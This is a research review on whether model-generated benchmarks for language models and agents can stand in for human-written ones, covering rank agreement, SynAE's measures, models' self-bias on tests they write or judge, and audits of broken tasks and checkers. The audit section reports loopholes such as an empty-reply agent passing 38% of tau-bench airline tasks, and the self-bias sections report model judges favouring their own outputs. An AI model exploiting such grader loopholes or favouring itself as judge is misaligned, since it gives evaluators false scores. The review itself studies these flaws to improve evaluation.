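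Llama went from first to last on full bundles. In that run, the models answered the question for all versions of a passage in one chat. When Gill and colleagues used a separate chat for each passage, Llama's full-bundle scores were nearly equal, at 27.9 on the human-written version and 27.3 on the generated one. GPT-4o also moved from last place to second on the human-written questions. If changing how the chats are arranged can reorder the models that much on a human-written test, then a different order on a synthetic test is weak evidence about the effect of authorship. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic versions cannot reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. Their results justify caution, but five models and a few dozen questions are too few to show how often the order really changes.

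None of these items is an agent task, and the size of the gap is weak evidence about agents. But for agent tasks too, a validity check does not measure difficulty, so designers have to run models on the tasks to find out how hard they are. The cost of checking also applies to agent tasks. Generating the items was cheap, but Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for the 1,242 human answers they needed to confirm which items were usable. An agent task has more parts to check. If the instruction, the records and the reference solution were each sound 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be sound in only 73% of tasks.

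There is no good reason to expect generated agent tasks to be easier in general than human-written ones. Keren and colleagues' generated extension of τ²-Bench was much harder than the original because they deliberately added vague customers and decoys. A long sequence of steps or a misleading database can also make an agent task hard, even when its instruction is plain.

### Results more favourable to synthetic tests

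A model that writes questions from a source document has an advantage over a model that must answer them from memory. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) use this advantage in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They give a model one section of a document, and it lists topics on which an expert could be tested and writes a difficult question for each, with an answer and a justification. The tested models answer without the document.

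Majurski and Matuszek took passages from twelve existing question sets, 100 from each, generated new questions about them, and compared how 13 models did on the generated and the human-written questions. When they pooled the questions of five generators, the Spearman correlation between the two orders was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, which a model marked, it was 0.61. The choice of generator mattered a great deal:

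| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Five generators pooled | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings change between the two formats, but the drop from 0.91 to 0.61 is large. The drop matters for agents because their work is closer to the open-ended format, since they aren't given four possible end states to choose from. The strongest generators did not always write the best tests. GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Gemma model in both formats.

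The "human-written" side of this comparison is partly synthetic, because Llama 4 Maverick reformatted the questions from eleven of the twelve sets. It supplied wrong options for the multiple-choice version and reworded questions that could not be answered without their passage. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question that names the Super Bowl, the stadium and the city. Maverick also ranked as the best multiple-choice generator, possibly because both the synthetic and the human-written questions had its style. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewording and found minimal differences, which reduces this concern.

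They found that their generated questions were longer than the human-written ones, and that the longest tended to be easier, apparently because the extra detail gave the answer away. This is the opposite of the relation between length and difficulty in CondaQA. The effect was strongest in the questions generated by GPT-4.1 mini, on which nearly every model scored close to 100%. Length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on whether the extra words add a condition the solver must satisfy or a clue to the answer.

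A stricter test used no shared passages. Majurski and Matuszek had gpt-oss-120b write questions from open textbooks in six subjects and compared the results with the matching parts of MMLU-Pro, an established exam-style benchmark. The Spearman correlation was 0.83, although the two sets covered different topics within each subject. They read 120 of the generated questions and found 111 completely correct. This 7.5% error rate does little harm when models differ as widely as these did, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. It would matter much more for two strong models a few points apart, and Majurski and Matuszek say their method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

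They also report Pearson correlations between the accuracy figures as a measure of agreement in absolute performance, with a value of 0.74 for the pooled multiple-choice questions. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It would be 1 even if every model scored 20 points higher on the synthetic test, so it does not measure whether scores on the two tests match.

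An earlier study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), measured how close models' scores on synthetic tests were to their scores on real ones. It tested six models on real and synthetic versions of three simpler language tasks. The first was intent detection, or working out what a user wants from a short request. On a set of airline enquiries, the synthetic versions put the models in nearly the same order as the real one, with a typical correlation of 0.94. But the average squared difference between real and synthetic scores was about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of around 24 percentage points. On a simpler set with seven possible intents instead of 17, both the order and the scores were about the same on the synthetic versions as on the real one.

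The models' ranking was less stable when they had to find and classify names in political texts. With partial credit for finding part of a name, the correlation for individual generators ranged from 0.09 to 0.71. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity, since one text can require several linked decisions. They recommend averaging over tests from several generators, but here averaging gave a correlation of only 0.20. Agent tasks also require many linked decisions, so these results are more relevant to agent evaluation than the good results for intent detection.

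### What people and models choose to invent

All these studies fixed the subject in advance by giving the generator a passage, a textbook or a list of intents, but designers of agent tasks often let the generator decide what the user wants. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared such choices by people and by GPT-4o. They showed 176 people a list of objects in a living room and asked them to invent activities to pass the time. They gave GPT-4o the same request, both with and without information about a particular participant's personal values and thinking style.

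When the room contained another person, 58% of the activities people invented involved more than one player, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's without a profile and 24% with one. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's ideas and 3% to 5% of the model's. With a profile, 74% of GPT-4o's activities were mental or artistic. Independent raters found the activities GPT-4o invented with a profile more mentally demanding and less physical than people's, but more novel and more fun.

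The study covers imagined pastimes and only one model, so its percentages do not transfer to office work or customer service. But the pattern is relevant to two common practices. Designers often give the generator a persona to make the tasks more varied and lifelike, as Xie and colleagues did for AgentSynth. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, detailed profiles did not bring the model's choices closer to people's. Designers also ask reviewers to rate tasks one at a time. A reviewer could like every one of GPT-4o's activities without noticing that almost none of them involve tidying up. Such omissions matter most when estimating success in deployment.

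### Comparisons within agent testing

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, may offer a comparison closer to agents' work. It has a "live" part with functions and requests from users and a non-live part that experts curated. LLM Stats' *BFCL v2* lists 2,251 items in the live version and describes the user contributions as a response to contamination and bias.

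The leaderboard's overall score cannot show whether models perform differently on synthetic and human-written requests. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, version 4 gives the live and non-live parts 10% each, while multi-turn and agentic tasks make up 70%. A model that scores 90% on the non-live part and 70% on the live part gets the same credit as one that scores 80% on both. Looking at the two parts separately would help, but they differ in their functions as well as in who wrote the requests. The split is also between curated and contributed items, which is not the same as model-written and human-written. A clean experiment would have people and a model each write requests for the same functions and score them with the same checker.

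Wang and colleagues' SynAE comes closer to a general method. It compares a synthetic set of agent traces with a reference set, where a trace is the record of one finished task: the user's instructions, the agent's replies, the tool calls and the final output. The comparison covers three properties:

- **Validity** is the share of traces whose tool calls or output accomplish what the user asked. By default, a language model judges this.
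- **Fidelity** is how closely the synthetic set resembles the reference set. It covers the wording and length of the conversations, the topics, the tools used and their order, and the scores of test agents on both sets.
- **Diversity** is how much the traces differ from one another. One measure, the Vendi score, is 1 for a set of identical items and rises to the number of items when no two are alike.

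To compare tool use, SynAE takes the share of calls that go to each tool and calculates the total variation distance between the two sets:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is tool i's share in the reference set and qᵢ its share in the synthetic set. The distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 if the sets have no tools in common. With invented figures for a shop like the one in τ-bench:

| Tool | Reference | Synthetic | Difference |
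| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Return an item | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Exchange an item | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 30 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.15. This means 15% of the synthetic calls would have to go to a different tool for the shares to match. The synthetic set has too few exchanges, which a team could correct.

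The tool-use distance ignores the order of the calls and their arguments, so it can be small even when the sets differ. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues filled a synthetic set with copies of a single conversation from T1, a benchmark of conversations about tourist attractions, and had a model regenerate the tool calls. The tool-use distance from the full T1 set was only 0.094, but the Vendi score for the conversations was 1, which revealed the copying. SynAE also compares which tool tends to follow which, to catch differences in order.

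### Repairing a skewed dataset

To show how a team might use these measures, Wang and colleagues damaged T1 and then tried to repair it. They removed 90% of the conversations about four types of attraction, including sport and culture. Diversity fell from 0.72 to 0.48 on a combined scale from 0 to 1.

The simple repair swapped keywords, so that a request for art attractions in Canada became one for sporting attractions. The rest of the conversation stayed the same, so the assistant might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The other repairs used NVIDIA NeMo, a commercial data-generation tool, to write new conversations with different models.

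| Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Swapped keywords | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o mini gave the best overall result. Swapping keywords scored highest on fidelity, although almost a fifth of the resulting traces no longer made sense. Validity alone did not distinguish the three NeMo versions. The table supports Wang and colleagues' main claim that no single number describes the quality of a synthetic set.

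The fidelity scores, however, evidently measure similarity to the skewed data, which gets a perfect 1.00. A fidelity of 0.94 therefore means that the repaired set resembles the skewed one, and a repair that fully restored the missing sport and culture conversations might score lower as a result. A team with a skewed sample of customer requests would have the same problem, because it would have no unskewed original to compare with.

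### What SynAE's own tests leave uncertain

Wang and colleagues propose SynAE for cases where records of agents' work are private or scarce, but the "real" data in their experiments are three public benchmarks: T1, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, and ACPBench, a set of planning puzzles. A typical ACPBench item describes cars, locations and a ferry, and asks whether a certain move is possible. Success on these benchmarks shows that SynAE can detect how one dataset differs from another, but it cannot show whether a synthetic set with high fidelity predicts how an agent will do with a company's customers. SynAE also works from fixed traces, and Wang and colleagues leave interactive environments to future work.

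The default judge is Mistral 7B, a small model. On 100 synthetic T1 traces, its kappa with human annotators was 0.61, lower than the 0.74 between two evaluators of AgentSynth's verifier. Its results on ACPBench are more worrying. It rated only 62.7% of items valid with the original questions unaltered, but 82.7% with a resampled set of those questions that had no deliberate duplicates. A small Llama model produced the accompanying answers, so the low rates could reflect wrong answers, mistaken verdicts or both. The 20-point difference between such similar sets makes the keyword repair's fall from 1.00 to 0.82 weaker evidence than it would be with a reliable judge, although the mismatched museum reply shows that the fault was real. Teams can replace the judge with a stronger model or fixed rules, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a newer commercial model would cost under $5 per dataset.

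SynAE's measure of rank agreement is the weakest part of these experiments, because they involve only three agents. Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so without ties the Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An unrelated test would reach 0.5 or more half the time by chance, and a perfect correlation one time in six. Nearly all of the reported correlations are 1 or 0.5, and the few zeros on ACPBench are possible only with ties.

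The three agents, which run on models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, also differ a lot in ability, so their order is easy to reproduce. When Wang and colleagues filled a set with copies of one of ACPBench's 260 questions, the agents ranked in the same order as on the full benchmark (a rank correlation of 1), but their success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 45.5 points.

On the original T1, the three agents succeeded in 100%, 64% and 96% of cases. On a set that NeMo generated with Nemotron at a moderate level of randomness, they succeeded in 100%, 32% and 30%. The correlation between the two sets of results fell from 1 to 0.5 because the last two agents swapped ranks, although only about two points separated them on the synthetic set. The more serious problem is that the third agent's success rate fell by 66 points, so a team that relied on the synthetic set would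 have rejected an agent that succeeded in 96% of the original cases.

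## Experiments on whether a generated test favours the model that wrote it

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions in Gill and colleagues' study, and it gained about as much from them as the other models did. But a study in which only one model writes the questions cannot show whether models generally do better on their own tests. In a better experiment, several models each write a test, and all of them take every test. Raw scores are still not enough, because some models write easier tests than others. Researchers therefore measure self-bias as the difference between a model's relative standing on its own test and its standing on a human-made test, or the rank the other models give it.

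### Measuring the author's advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of mathematics and language understanding. The human-made tests for comparison were MATH and MMLU-Pro. A model's relative score is its score divided by the mean score of a group of reference models on the same test. Its self-bias is its relative score on its own test minus its relative score on the human-made one:

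B = s(own) / r(own) − s(human) / r(human),

where s is the model's score and r is the reference mean. Suppose a model scores 80 on its own test, where the reference mean is 64, and 66 on the human-made test, where the mean is 60. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.15. Dividing by the mean allows for the fact that its own test was easier for everyone.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a reference mean of 60, a self-bias of 0.103 amounts to about six points, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

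A statistical check of the human-made tests, which served as the baseline, found signs of contamination in two of the seven models on the mathematics test and in four on the language test. Contamination raises a model's relative score on the human-made test, so its self-bias looks smaller than it is. This distorts the figures for individual models but not the averages, because the seven models that wrote the tests were also the reference group, and a reference group's relative scores always average 1. The average self-bias is therefore the models' average relative score on their own tests minus 1, regardless of their scores on the human-made test.

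Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by changing one part of a test at a time. A label here is the answer the test treats as correct.

| Possible cause | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The model's questions, with another model's wording and labels | 0.025 | 0.008 |
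| Style | Human-written questions in the model's wording, with human labels | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels account for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of subject accounts for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%. This split is approximate. In mathematics the three effects add up to 0.137, more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain, so they must overlap. The wrong-label figure also comes from human-written questions, which a model may find harder or easier to label than its own.

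### Why an author gains from its own mistakes

If a model labels a question wrongly and later makes the same mistake as a test-taker, the test marks its answer correct. For example, a test of 100 questions might have ten wrong labels. If the model that wrote the test repeats eight of those errors, and an equally able model happens to make only two of them, the first gains eight undeserved points and the second gains two.

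| | Author | Other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers to the 90 correctly labelled questions | 72 | 72 |
| Answers that match one of the ten wrong labels | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers that the test marks wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Other wrong answers to those ten questions | 0 | 6 |
| Measured score | 80 | 74 |
| True score | 74 | 74 |

The lead a model gains on a test it wrote is the share of wrong labels times the difference in how often it and the other model repeat those errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, and the model that wrote the test repeats 80% of the errors while the other repeats 20%, the lead is 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points. A better model could lose points by answering correctly where the label is wrong. If both models always made the same mistakes, the lead would disappear, but both scores would be too high.

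An error rate of ten wrong labels in a hundred is realistic. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge, and it rated 12.3% of the generated labels wrong on average, from about 7% for QwQ-32B to 18% for Qwen-Plus.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own labels at least as often, on average, as with labels from the group as a whole. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. The chance that it gives the same answer in two independent attempts is Σ pᵢ(y)², and the chance that it matches a label from model j is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Averaged over T models, the advantage of self-labelling is

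(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]².

This sum of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all models have the same answer probabilities. The proof concerns agreement, not accuracy, so the true answer does not appear in the formula.

An individual model can still do worse on its own labels than on another model's. If model A answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 90% of the time and model B does so 60% of the time, B matches its own earlier answer in 52% of cases and A's in 58%. A model whose answers vary more may therefore score higher on a test written by a more consistent model.

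### Authors that also mark the answers

A text can have several correct translations, so a model that writes a translation test often judges the results too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 in both roles. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three translated every text into English.

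Xu and colleagues measured self-bias with ranks instead of scores. They took the average rank a model gave itself and subtracted the average rank the other two models gave it. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative result means the model favours itself.

| Model | Rank on its own benchmark | Average rank on the other two | Self-bias when it writes and judges | Self-bias when it only writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
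| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | −0.55 | −0.09 |

Each model ranked itself first, so someone choosing a translation system would get a different winner from each benchmark. In the last column, where a separate program for rating translations replaced the judging models, most of Claude's self-bias disappeared, but most of GPT-4.1's remained. When the models only judged, using human-written texts, the figures were −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT-4.1 and −0.30 for Claude. GPT-4.1's figure for judging alone is larger than its figure for both roles, so the two effects don't simply add up.

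Comparing the rank a model gives itself with the rank its peers give it can make a fair model look biased. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally good. A and C give every model an average rank of 2, while B ranks itself 1 and the others 2.5 on average. A's peers then give it an average rank of 2.25, so A appears to have a self-bias of −0.25 even though it judged fairly. Xu and colleagues therefore call their measure relative self-preference. This objection applies less to the results for writing alone, because an outside program did the scoring.

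Xu and colleagues trace part of the bias to repetitive text. They asked for varied topics, styles and lengths, yet each model's texts resembled one another more than those of other models. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, the same phrases recurred at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeated a single word more than 50 times, and Gemini translated the passage as an ordinary sentence about "various other activities". When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of its translations, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude.

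Gemini thus had an advantage with its own garbled texts, but repetition cannot fully explain self-bias, because Claude produced no such texts and had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and judged.

Another cause, closer to how designers build agent tasks, is that a model that has to supply a solution with each problem may avoid problems it cannot solve. When a model had to supply a translation with each text, it wrote texts that it could translate better. On the rating program's scale, where lower is better, Gemini's result for Bemba improved from 8.5 to 2.7, although Claude's improved only from 4.1 to 3.9.

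Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge open-ended chatbot prompts, and report almost no self-bias in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21 in English, about the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. Most agent benchmarks are in English, so the repetition problem probably matters less for them, but GPT-4.1's result is a reason not to assume that English removes self-bias.

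### What reduces self-bias

Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies, separately and together. They pooled the author models' lists of topics before any questions were written, then gave each question to a randomly chosen author model for rewording. To correct labels, they showed an author model all the models' answers to a question and had it reconsider its own. Finally, they combined questions from several author models into one test of the same size, first in equal shares and then with more weight for models whose tests agreed with the combined results.

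The correlations in this table are Pearson correlations between the reference models' scores on the generated and human-made tests.

| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original generated tests | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.68 |
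| Label correction only | 0.111 | 0.83 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| All three, authors in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| All three, authors weighted | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects (the third was commonsense reasoning) and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It required about 30% more model usage.

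Combining questions from several author models accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely through dilution. With self-bias at 0.100 in mathematics, a model that wrote a third of the questions should have an advantage of about 0.033 on the whole test. The measured advantage was 0.031 when three authors contributed equally. With seven authors, the expected advantage was 0.014 and the measured one was 0.008. The individual questions can be as biased as before, but each author wrote only a few of them, and the authors' advantages partly cancel. A model outside the group wrote none of the questions, so it remains at a slight disadvantage.

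Label correction on its own cut self-bias by only 8% in mathematics and 27% in language understanding, which is surprising because wrong labels seemed to be the main cause. The share of correct labels rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the mistakes remained. The model that wrote the test still made the final decision on each label, and Gemini's labels became slightly less accurate.

For translation, Xu and colleagues tried filtering for diversity. They kept the 50 of each model's 200 texts that were least like the rest and compared them with 50 random ones. When the models only wrote the texts, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 and GPT-4.1's from −0.24 to −0.20, while Claude's went from −0.05 to +0.05. Filtering the texts cannot correct a judge's preference for its own translations, and when the models also judged, GPT-4.1's self-bias did not shrink and Claude's only went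 from −0.62 to −0.60.

### Do these results carry over to agents?

Neither study used agent tasks. Agent benchmarks often have an executable checker, a program that inspects the final state of a database or file, so they may have no model-written answer key or judging model. This should remove part of the label problem, but a model may still have chosen the reference solution that the program enforces, and the program does not affect which tasks the author chose to write.

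The most direct evidence about agents comes from Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*. Their tasks use real online tools, such as share-price lookup services. One model invents a goal, an agent pursues it with the live tools, and a model from a different family turns the successful run into a list of required effects. A program then checks whether a tested agent produces those effects in all three attempts. Models from several families wrote the tasks, so Kamiński and colleagues could compare each agent's success on its own family's tasks with its success on the rest.

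Averaged over 17 agents, the own-family advantage was only 0.5 percentage points, but the individual differences were large:

| Agent | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.2% | 39.3% | +8.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.7% | 46.3% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 45.1% | 52.0% | −7.0 |
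| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

These differences don't measure self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' sense, because Kamiński and colleagues did not adjust them for difficulty. GLM's tasks may have been easier for every agent, and Claude's harder. Dividing each agent's score by the other agents' scores on the same tasks would settle this. Some groups of tasks are also small. The published percentages imply that GPT's family wrote about 46 of the 750 tasks and Claude's about 30.

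The small average is weaker evidence than it looks because the 17 agents come from only ten families, and six are Qwen models. Counting each family once gives an average advantage of about 2 points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +13. The average score on this benchmark was 28%, so a self-bias as large as the one in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics tests would amount to about 3 points. The results are consistent with an effect of that size and with no effect.

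The ranking hardly changed when Kamiński and colleagues excluded from each agent's score the tasks written by a model from its own family. The new order had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with the old one. GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and its score fell from 50.3% to 46.4%. The ranking was stable again mostly because any advantage on own-family tasks is averaged over the whole benchmark. For GPT-5.4 mini, a 28-point advantage on 46 tasks adds less than 2 points to its score on all 750.

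The checker can also produce an agent version of the wrong-label problem. To keep the test fair, tools give the tested agents recorded responses, and a call with no match in the recording returns an error. An agent that takes a route the original agent never tried therefore fails, even if the route would have worked. For one strong model, reviewers would have passed half of the runs that the program failed (230 of 461 verdicts). If models from the original agent's family tend to take the same routes it did, they will pass more often than equally capable models from other families. Kamiński and colleagues did not have several models write requirements from the same run, so nobody knows how much the choice of model to write them matters here.

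Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, changed the author and kept the subjects fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written their tasks, in which a phone assistant works from a user's images. They gave GPT-5.4 the same outlines to write up, and 100 of its 258 attempts survived the automatic checks. Four agents then tried 100 tasks by each author:

| Agent | Gemini's tasks | GPT-5.4's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
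| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 26% |

GPT-5.4 did worse on its own tasks than on Gemini's, but so did the other agents. No person had reviewed GPT-5.4's tasks, so some may have been impossible. Relative to the four-agent mean, GPT-5.4's score went from 0.96 on Gemini's tasks to 0.91 on its own, so there is no sign of self-bias. However, with only 100 tasks from each model, a moderate advantage could easily go unnoticed. The experiment also could not detect a bias in the choice of subject, because both models wrote their tasks from the same outlines. None of the four agents was a Gemini model, so the experiment did not test whether the released benchmark favours the model family that wrote it.

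Ma and colleagues had three models judge the same runs and found that the Qwen judge favoured Qwen agents. It gave them success rates that were on average 6.8 points higher than Gemini's verdicts did, but raised those of other agents by only 1.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, their usual judge, showed almost no preference for Claude agents.

In *GoldiBench* (2026), agents edit images and graphics in programs such as GIMP and Blender. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.3 each wrote 250 of the 500 tasks. At the middle level of difficulty, Qwen3.5 passed 9.9% of its own tasks and 11.0% of GLM's. GLM passed 5.6% of its own and 2.8% of Qwen's, but that is a difference of about 14 passes against 7, and some models from other families showed differences of similar size between the two sets of tasks.

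Outside agent testing, *RankJudge* (2026) reports that a model's rank can depend on which model wrote the test. The benchmark measures how well models judge conversations, which were generated twice from the same documents, once by GPT-5.5 and once by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on its own conversations but seventh on those by Opus. Opus rose from eleventh on GPT-5.5's conversations to third on its own. The other judges' ranks hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

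By contrast, *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting social roles, reports no advantage for GPT-4.1, which wrote the test. The paper bases this partly on Gemini 2.5 Flash beating GPT-4.1. That doesn't rule out self-bias, since a weaker model can gain from writing the test and still score lower. The models' order also stayed much the same when another model wrote the scenarios, which is stronger evidence against self-bias.

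Using several models to write tests helps only if they don't share the same bias. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that agents may generate security tasks around the narrow range of weaknesses they learned about in training, and recommends varying the models, their training data and their tools. That may be difficult, because developers often train models on the output of other companies' models. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), which used only DeepSeek models to generate its coding problems, judges that this gave the DeepSeek family a minimal advantage, but notes that training on other models' output makes bias harder to measure. If the model that wrote a test has learned the same habits as another family, comparing their scores will miss the advantage they share.

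The choice of subject is the least tested reason why an agent benchmark might favour the model that wrote it, although common methods of building tasks could easily cause such a bias. AgentSynth and DynamicMCPBench keep only tasks that an agent completed during construction. This rule excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes tasks that were too hard for that agent, so another model that could solve them gets no credit. To measure this effect, researchers would have to let several models choose their own goals for the same tools, keep the goals that people could reach but the model that chose them did not, and run every agent on all of them.

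## Audits of faulty tasks and faulty grading

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, models gained from their own tests mainly because some labels were wrong. An agent task has more parts that can be wrong, and a fault in one can change any agent's score. Auditors look for such faults by checking whether a correct solution to each task would pass and an incorrect one would fail.

### How an audit works

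The simplest check is to read the instruction, the reference solution and the checker side by side. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had a model do this for 731 programming tasks without running any code. The model looked for faults such as requirements that the tests enforce but the instruction omits, and it flagged 161 tasks.

Someone who already knows the reference solution can easily overlook what the instruction leaves out, so auditors also have people or agents attempt the task. Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which had not been found by reading the tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent must list the applications on a Mac, using the folder's name for any application whose own name is unreadable. Two set-ups followed this instruction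 and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

A check that takes less work is to confirm that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. If the reference solution passes, the checker accepts at least one solution, but the instruction may still lack the information needed to find it.

Experts can also compare the checker's verdicts, both passes and failures, with their own. The result depends on the standard the experts apply. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewers judged whether a software project could accept an agent's code without substantial further work. They considered documentation and code quality as well as function, so code that follows the instruction could still fail their review.

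### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that sends only empty replies. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) because the checker cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. Only 6% of the shop tasks have this flaw. Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks ask for text from the database, and the checker only looks for that text somewhere in the replies, so an agent that copies out the whole database passes them.

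This doesn't mean that every airline score is 38 points too high, because an agent that looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses should pass. The GPT-4o agent scored less than 38% overall, so it must have failed some of these tasks, presumably by making a change that the policy forbids. But an agent that handles most requests badly and rarely changes anything could score 40%. A designer could require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing, or at least publish the do-nothing score beside the others.

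Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. The first part covers the task, for instance whether the environment still contains data from an earlier run. The second covers the checker, for instance whether it accepts correct answers that are worded differently. The third covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and known weaknesses.

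Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. The errors inflated some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, which tests the writing of fast code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout, and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's success rate on the browser section by 28 points. Some set-ups also let agents pass without doing the task.

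Zhu and colleagues chose these ten benchmarks for their popularity and range, so the seven-in-ten figure can't be generalized to all agent benchmarks. It does show that faults remained in widely used benchmarks.

### Errors in early generated requests

An early audit of generated material covered two collections of tool-use requests that ChatGPT had written: ToolBench, and the smaller ToolAlpaca. Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, defined six kinds of error, three in the request and three in the sequence of tool calls supplied as its solution. They then had ChatGPT look for these errors in the training data:

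| Error | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request omits a necessary detail | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Parts of the request are unrelated | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Tools cannot fulfil the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| A call has a wrong, missing or invented value | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Calls do not cover the whole request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Unnecessary calls | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one error | 84.0% | 44.8% |

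One request is for the films of "a famous actor", with no name given. Another is for a new temporary email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch messages. In a third, the user asks about the weather in "a specific location", and the supplied solution looks up San Francisco.

Iskander and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts with human annotations of 50 items from each collection. For ToolBench, 89% of the items ChatGPT flagged had a real error, and it flagged 95% of the faulty items. Adjusting the 84.0% of items flagged for both figures gives a true error rate of about 79% (84.0 × 0.89 / 0.95). The same calculation for ToolAlpaca gives about 37%. These estimates are rough because only 50 items were annotated per collection.

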